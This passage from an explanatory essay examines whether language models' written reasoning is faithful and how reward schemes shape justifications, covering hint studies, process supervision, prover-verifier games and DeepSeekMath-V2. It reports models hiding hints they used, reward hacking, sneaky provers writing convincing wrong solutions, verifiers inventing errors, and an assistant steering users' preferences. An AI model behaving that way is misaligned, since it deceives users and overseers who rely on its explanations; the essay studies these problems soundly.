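Their third piece of evidence is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma did so nearly 90% of the time for the professor hint. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its explanations would also reach that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89), and a user who reads one explanation would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts barely raised the small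 models' rates. Their automated judge was also poor at detecting mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the first result held up when they kept only texts containing none of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't make the stated argument wrong, or even irrelevant to the answer. But the omission can lead readers to predict the model's behavior wrongly. A reader who sees only the chemistry will expect the model to pick A again without the professor's hint, when it actually picks B. Calling a justification incomplete also doesn't excuse false statements in it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models used hints in a question while writing that they saw none.

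For an examiner, the hardest case is a hint that points to the right answer, such as a leaked answer key. The justification may then contain no flaw, unlike a justification for a wrong answer, which has one that a good marker might find. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Easy and hard questions

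Another reply is that models have to rely on their written reasoning when a question is hard enough. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses for work it can't do in one go. METR also suggests that even chains of thought that leave things out may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

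Lanham and colleagues found some evidence that models rely more on their written reasoning when a question is harder for them. On addition problems, whose difficulty could be controlled, models depended more on that reasoning when there were more or longer numbers to add. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model could answer more questions without it.

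*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B using probes, small programs trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. On easy MMLU questions, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model at that point cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On GPQA Diamond it cut the text by up to 30%, so the model needed more of the written reasoning to reach its answer.

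This is good evidence that difficulty makes models use the text they write, but not that it makes the text complete or honest. Models still took unacknowledged shortcuts on Putnam problems, which are very hard. As models approach full marks on an exam, they find more of its questions easy, and their justifications become less likely to show how they chose their answers. This is consistent with the medical results in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, where correct answers often had the less faithful reasons.

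### Explanations taken from the computation itself

These tests are largely unnecessary when the explanation comes from the proof that produced the answer, as in MYCIN and, apart from the freedom its English templates allowed, the Halo Pilot. Lyu and colleagues (2023) brought part of this guarantee to language models. Their model translates a question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. For the question about televisions, the program could be:

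```
owners = 0.30
four_or_more = 0.24 * owners
print(four_or_more)
```

The program prints 0.072, or 7.2%. A reader can predict that changing 0.30 to 0.40 will make it print 0.096. No experiment on the model is needed to show that the multiplication produced the answer.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. A language model still wrote the multiplication step, and a hint in the question could have led it to write something else. Lanham and colleagues warn that the model may have settled on an answer before it writes such reasoning. Young adds that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code, which would include most of a law exam.

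Faithful explanations help people predict a system's other answers, even when the explanations are unsound. A chemist who saw SRI's false rule about Lewis acids in a justification could predict which other questions the system would get wrong. A language model, however, can give the same false rule and then answer the next question correctly, or give the true rule and answer incorrectly.

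## Training models to give better justifications

Developers also use marks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, training reinforces all the text that led to a correct answer, even if the reasoning was unsound.

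### Two solutions with the same reward

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, discuss a school arithmetic problem. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12. Here are two invented solutions:

| | First solution | Second solution |
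|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Two masks on each of three outings make 2 × 3 = 6 a day. | Two masks and two days make 2 + 2 = 4. |
| Step 2 | Over two days, that is 6 × 2 = 12. | With three outings, that is 4 × 3 = 12. |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Step labels | correct, correct | incorrect, incorrect |

The second solution wrongly adds masks to days and reaches 12 only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. For three days, the first method correctly gives 18, while the second gives (2 + 3) × 3 = 15. Outcome supervision rewards both solutions equally. It also gives no reward to a solution with a sound method and an error in the last line.

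The model's actual mistake was milder. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled the number to get 12. Rewarding a model only for the final answer gives it no reason to stop writing such sentences.

### Learning from step labels

For process supervision, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators find the first major mistake in each solution. A step was a major mistake if it was false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

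They used the labels to train a reward model, a language model that reads a solution and predicts after each step whether everything so far is correct. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on answers alone. For this model, they labelled every step correct if the final answer was right, so both steps of the faulty mask solution would have counted as correct.

A reward model can pick the best of many finished solutions, or it can guide training. In the step-by-step version of this training, the model being trained writes 96 candidates for the next step, and the program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This repeats until the solution is complete, and the model then trains on that solution.

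The researchers compared these methods on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. In every row below, the model wrote 96 solutions and the program chose one, by majority vote or with a reward model. Reasoning errors are the share of right answers whose solutions had at least one wrong step.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
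| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer rewards | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewards from an answer-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
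| Imitation, then rewards from an answer-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of wrong answers. But the model trained on answer rewards gave a right answer with no wrong step on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the model that imitated human solutions (both figures come from multiplying out the rates). Scoring only the answers would miss most of that difference.

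The reasoning figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed, so small gaps in the last column are weak evidence of a real difference. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it included only errors both annotators found, and 31.7% if it included every error either of them found.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI first released in 2023, moved to the harder problems in the MATH competition set. Labellers rated each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and OpenAI published 800,000 of these labels. With a reward model trained on them, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision.

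However, the researchers compared how well reward models chose between solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. The two large reward models also learned from different solutions. The answer-trained one had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the labellers for the other concentrated on wrong ones that looked convincing. That choice of solutions could account for some of the advantage, so the researchers also ran a smaller, more controlled comparison.

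Wrong steps are also fairly rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) found errors in 129 of 1,152 steps across 150 questions from the same data. A grader that passed every step would therefore be right 89% of the time without catching any errors.

### Cheaper labels

Much of the later work aimed to replace the human labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one popular method, used in a 2023 system called Math-Shepherd. A program cuts off a solution after some step and has the model finish it many times. If the continuations often reach the right answer, the step counts as good. But a nonsensical step can also earn a good label. In the mask problem, a model can continue from "2 + 2 = 4", multiply by three and get the right answer, 12.

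*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that step graders also typically failed on unfamiliar problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step in words.

Newer methods use such criticism or formal proof. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model criticises a grader's analysis of a solution, then combines the two into an improved analysis for training, without an answer key. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a grader that reads only ordinary language. The trained grader's verdict on a new proof is still a prediction, even though its training labels came from a mechanical check.

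### Helpful and sneaky provers

Another approach rewards solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained an OpenAI model on school arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and their accuracy and speed fell. According to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to spot errors.

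The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of each, from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

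Both models then start again from their original state, but the verifier's new training data includes the latest prover's tricks.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, for an average of 1:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
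|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is right but unconvincing, so even the helpful prover loses a point for it. This penalty encourages clear writing, but it also discourages correct methods that the verifier can't follow.

Over several rounds of the game, the helpful prover got more problems right, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, far more of its solutions were correct than the original model's, and they were as easy to judge, but no easier. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

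The sneaky prover's errors became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, but this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The verifiers became harder to fool. Separately trained sneaky provers could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round. After the initial round, they found no exploit within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Training with a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions, and training with one that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was unstable.

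The method uses no step labels and counts a solution as right if its final answer matches the key. The faulty mask solution would therefore count as right, and the helpful prover would earn a reward for making it convincing. The experiment covered one set of easy problems, where correct answers from faulty reasoning may be uncommon.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by training a solver to get answers right and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. Training was stable and accuracy didn't fall, but the method hasn't yet been tested with human readers. The translator has to keep the solver's solution, but that solution may not show how the solver reached its answer.

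Human readers matter because the theory assumes a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and can't be fooled by any prover of the same kind. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can misjudge even a check they were told to make.

### A grader that has to find real errors

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained to write and mark proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) explains that rewarding correct final answers can't train a model on problems that ask only for a proof. The researchers collected 17,503 competition proof problems, had a model attempt them, and had experts score a sample of the attempts. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

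A second model, the verifier, learned to list a proof's problems and then score it. Its reward was

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

provided that it followed the required format. But this reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier can invent an error, give the proof 0 and earn full reward. The verifier is then giving a right answer with a false justification.

The researchers closed the loophole by rating the verifier's justifications. Experts rated whether the errors it listed were real and whether they justified its score. The researchers trained a meta-verifier on these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores for proofs were as accurate as before, so checking only those scores would have shown no improvement. However, the meta-verifier produced both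 averages, and the researchers had trained the verifier to get high ratings from it.

The proof writer had a related problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement × quality of the self-assessment

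Agreement is 1 minus the gap between the writer's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The meta-verifier rates the quality of the writer's self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the writer earns 0 for claiming the proof was perfect and 0.24 for correctly describing the fatal error. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

This works only if the verifier is accurate enough. Suppose the verifier passes a certain kind of flawed proof with probability q, and the meta-verifier accepts any self-assessment that agrees with the verifier. The writer's reward for the proof itself doesn't depend on its self-assessment. Claiming that the proof is perfect adds 0.24q to the reward on average, and reporting the flaw adds 0.24(1 − q). Reporting the flaw therefore has the higher expected reward only if the verifier catches it more than half the time.

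As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check any errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof got a score of 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers report that, in spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

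Experts also marked the final model's best competition proofs, which earned gold-medal scores, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy its own verifier. Those proofs came from a search with up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 analyses of each proof. The comparison of the model's single attempts with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier marked them and might have favoured the model trained to satisfy it. Shao and colleagues don't report training the same model on answer rewards alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from marking proofs.

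### Rubric rewards in medicine

In subjects without proofs, a rubric can supply the reward. In the Spanish medical exam question whose answer is lung cancer, a model gave a false reason for rejecting pulmonary fibrosis. A rubric for that question could award part of the mark for choosing lung cancer and part for giving a sound reason to reject each of the other options.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, used a related reward to train a medical model with 32 billion parameters. It combined accuracy, format and the quality of the reasoning. The training method compares several responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

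advantage = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four responses all choose lung cancer, but one rejects fibrosis for the false reason. If only the answer counts, all four get a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If a rubric lowers the faulty response's reward to 0.5, that response has an advantage of about −1.7 and each of the others has about +0.6.

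But a deduction of a tenth of a mark would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks too. When all the responses have the right answer, a grader's mistake about a trivial point can affect training as much as a real clinical error in a response.

Gazal-R1 scored 87.1% on MedQA, but that score measures only its answers, so it doesn't show whether its justifications improved. Adly and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on multiple-choice questions can reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and they report problems with reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the intended task). Other parts of a reward can also change justifications in ways unrelated to their soundness. For example, a penalty for excessive length cut the average response from 1,428 tokens (pieces of text) to 245, though the average later rose to 465.

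### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning anyway

Sound reasoning usually produces more right answers than bad reasoning, so answer rewards should favour it to some extent. How much depends on how often a faulty derivation reaches the right answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, all of those are right, and faulty attempts are right with probability f. The share of rewarded attempts that are sound is then

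0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f) = 1 / (1 + f)

If f is 5%, which is plausible when the answer is a large number, 95% of the rewarded attempts are sound. That share falls to 83% if f is 20%, as with blind guessing among five options, and to 67% if f is 50%, as with guessing on a yes-or-no question. Repeating the process removes more of the faulty attempts, but only those whose method sometimes fails. If a shortcut or a memorised answer works on every training question, f is 100% and the reward never discourages it.

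The best evidence for answer rewards is an unexpected result from Uesato and colleagues' experiment. The answer-trained reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used such a reward model to train a model that had seen only five worked examples, reasoning errors fell to 5.5%. Answer labels can therefore improve reasoning if they are first used to train a grader that reads the steps. They also require much less labelling, at one to four tokens a question instead of hundreds for a full solution.

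Using answer rewards directly gave a less clear result, with reasoning slightly worse by one measure and slightly better by another. Adding them after imitation raised the share of right answers with reasoning errors from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference well within the noise. But because more answers were right, the share of all problems with a right answer and no wrong step rose from about 69% to 70%.

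Shao and colleagues credit answer rewards with raising models from poor to near-perfect scores within about a year in competitions that ask for numerical answers. But they also report that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. Uesato and colleagues warn that their own results may depend on the subject, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. Faulty reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer on a medical multiple-choice question.

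### Learning to please the grader

Rewarding justifications creates a different risk, because a model can learn to write whatever its grader scores highly. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for its verifier's score, without checking whether the answer was correct. Provers learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally made it harder to fool, and some medium-sized verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 steps of prover training. Human readers did not get better at judging the solutions, but this finding also comes from the flawed pilot study.

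Preference training, which rewards the responses that people or other models prefer, can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues had three language models check one model's arithmetic solutions from before and after this training. The checkers accepted some wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. When they also saw the justification, they caught 72% of those wrong answers in the solutions from before preference training and 60% in the solutions from after it.

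*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step graders bring back a problem that answer checks had solved. Models can game a learned grader more easily than a program that compares answers with a key, and the grader's verdicts are hard to explain. The paper proposes having programs check the steps instead, which is possible only where someone can specify the conditions each step must satisfy.

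But models can game outcome-based rewards too. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that earns rewards for user satisfaction and so steers users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Marking each action on its own merits, and not by its results, removes the reward for that kind of manipulation.

These rewards also don't directly test whether a justification is faithful. A model that remembers an answer can write a sound derivation of it and earn full marks from every grader described here. Training a model's chain of thought to look good could even make the reasoning less informative, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that such training might encourage a model to hide its intentions. This is one reason they suggested a separate translator. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) instead links claims in a model's explanation to the verdict of an outside program, such as Lean, and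 uses that verdict to train or audit the model's internal activity as it writes.

Anyone evaluating a model's justifications needs to know which grader was used to train the model. If the same LLM judge is used for both training and evaluation, a high score may only show that the model learned to satisfy that judge, and training won't have discouraged the errors that the judge tends to miss.
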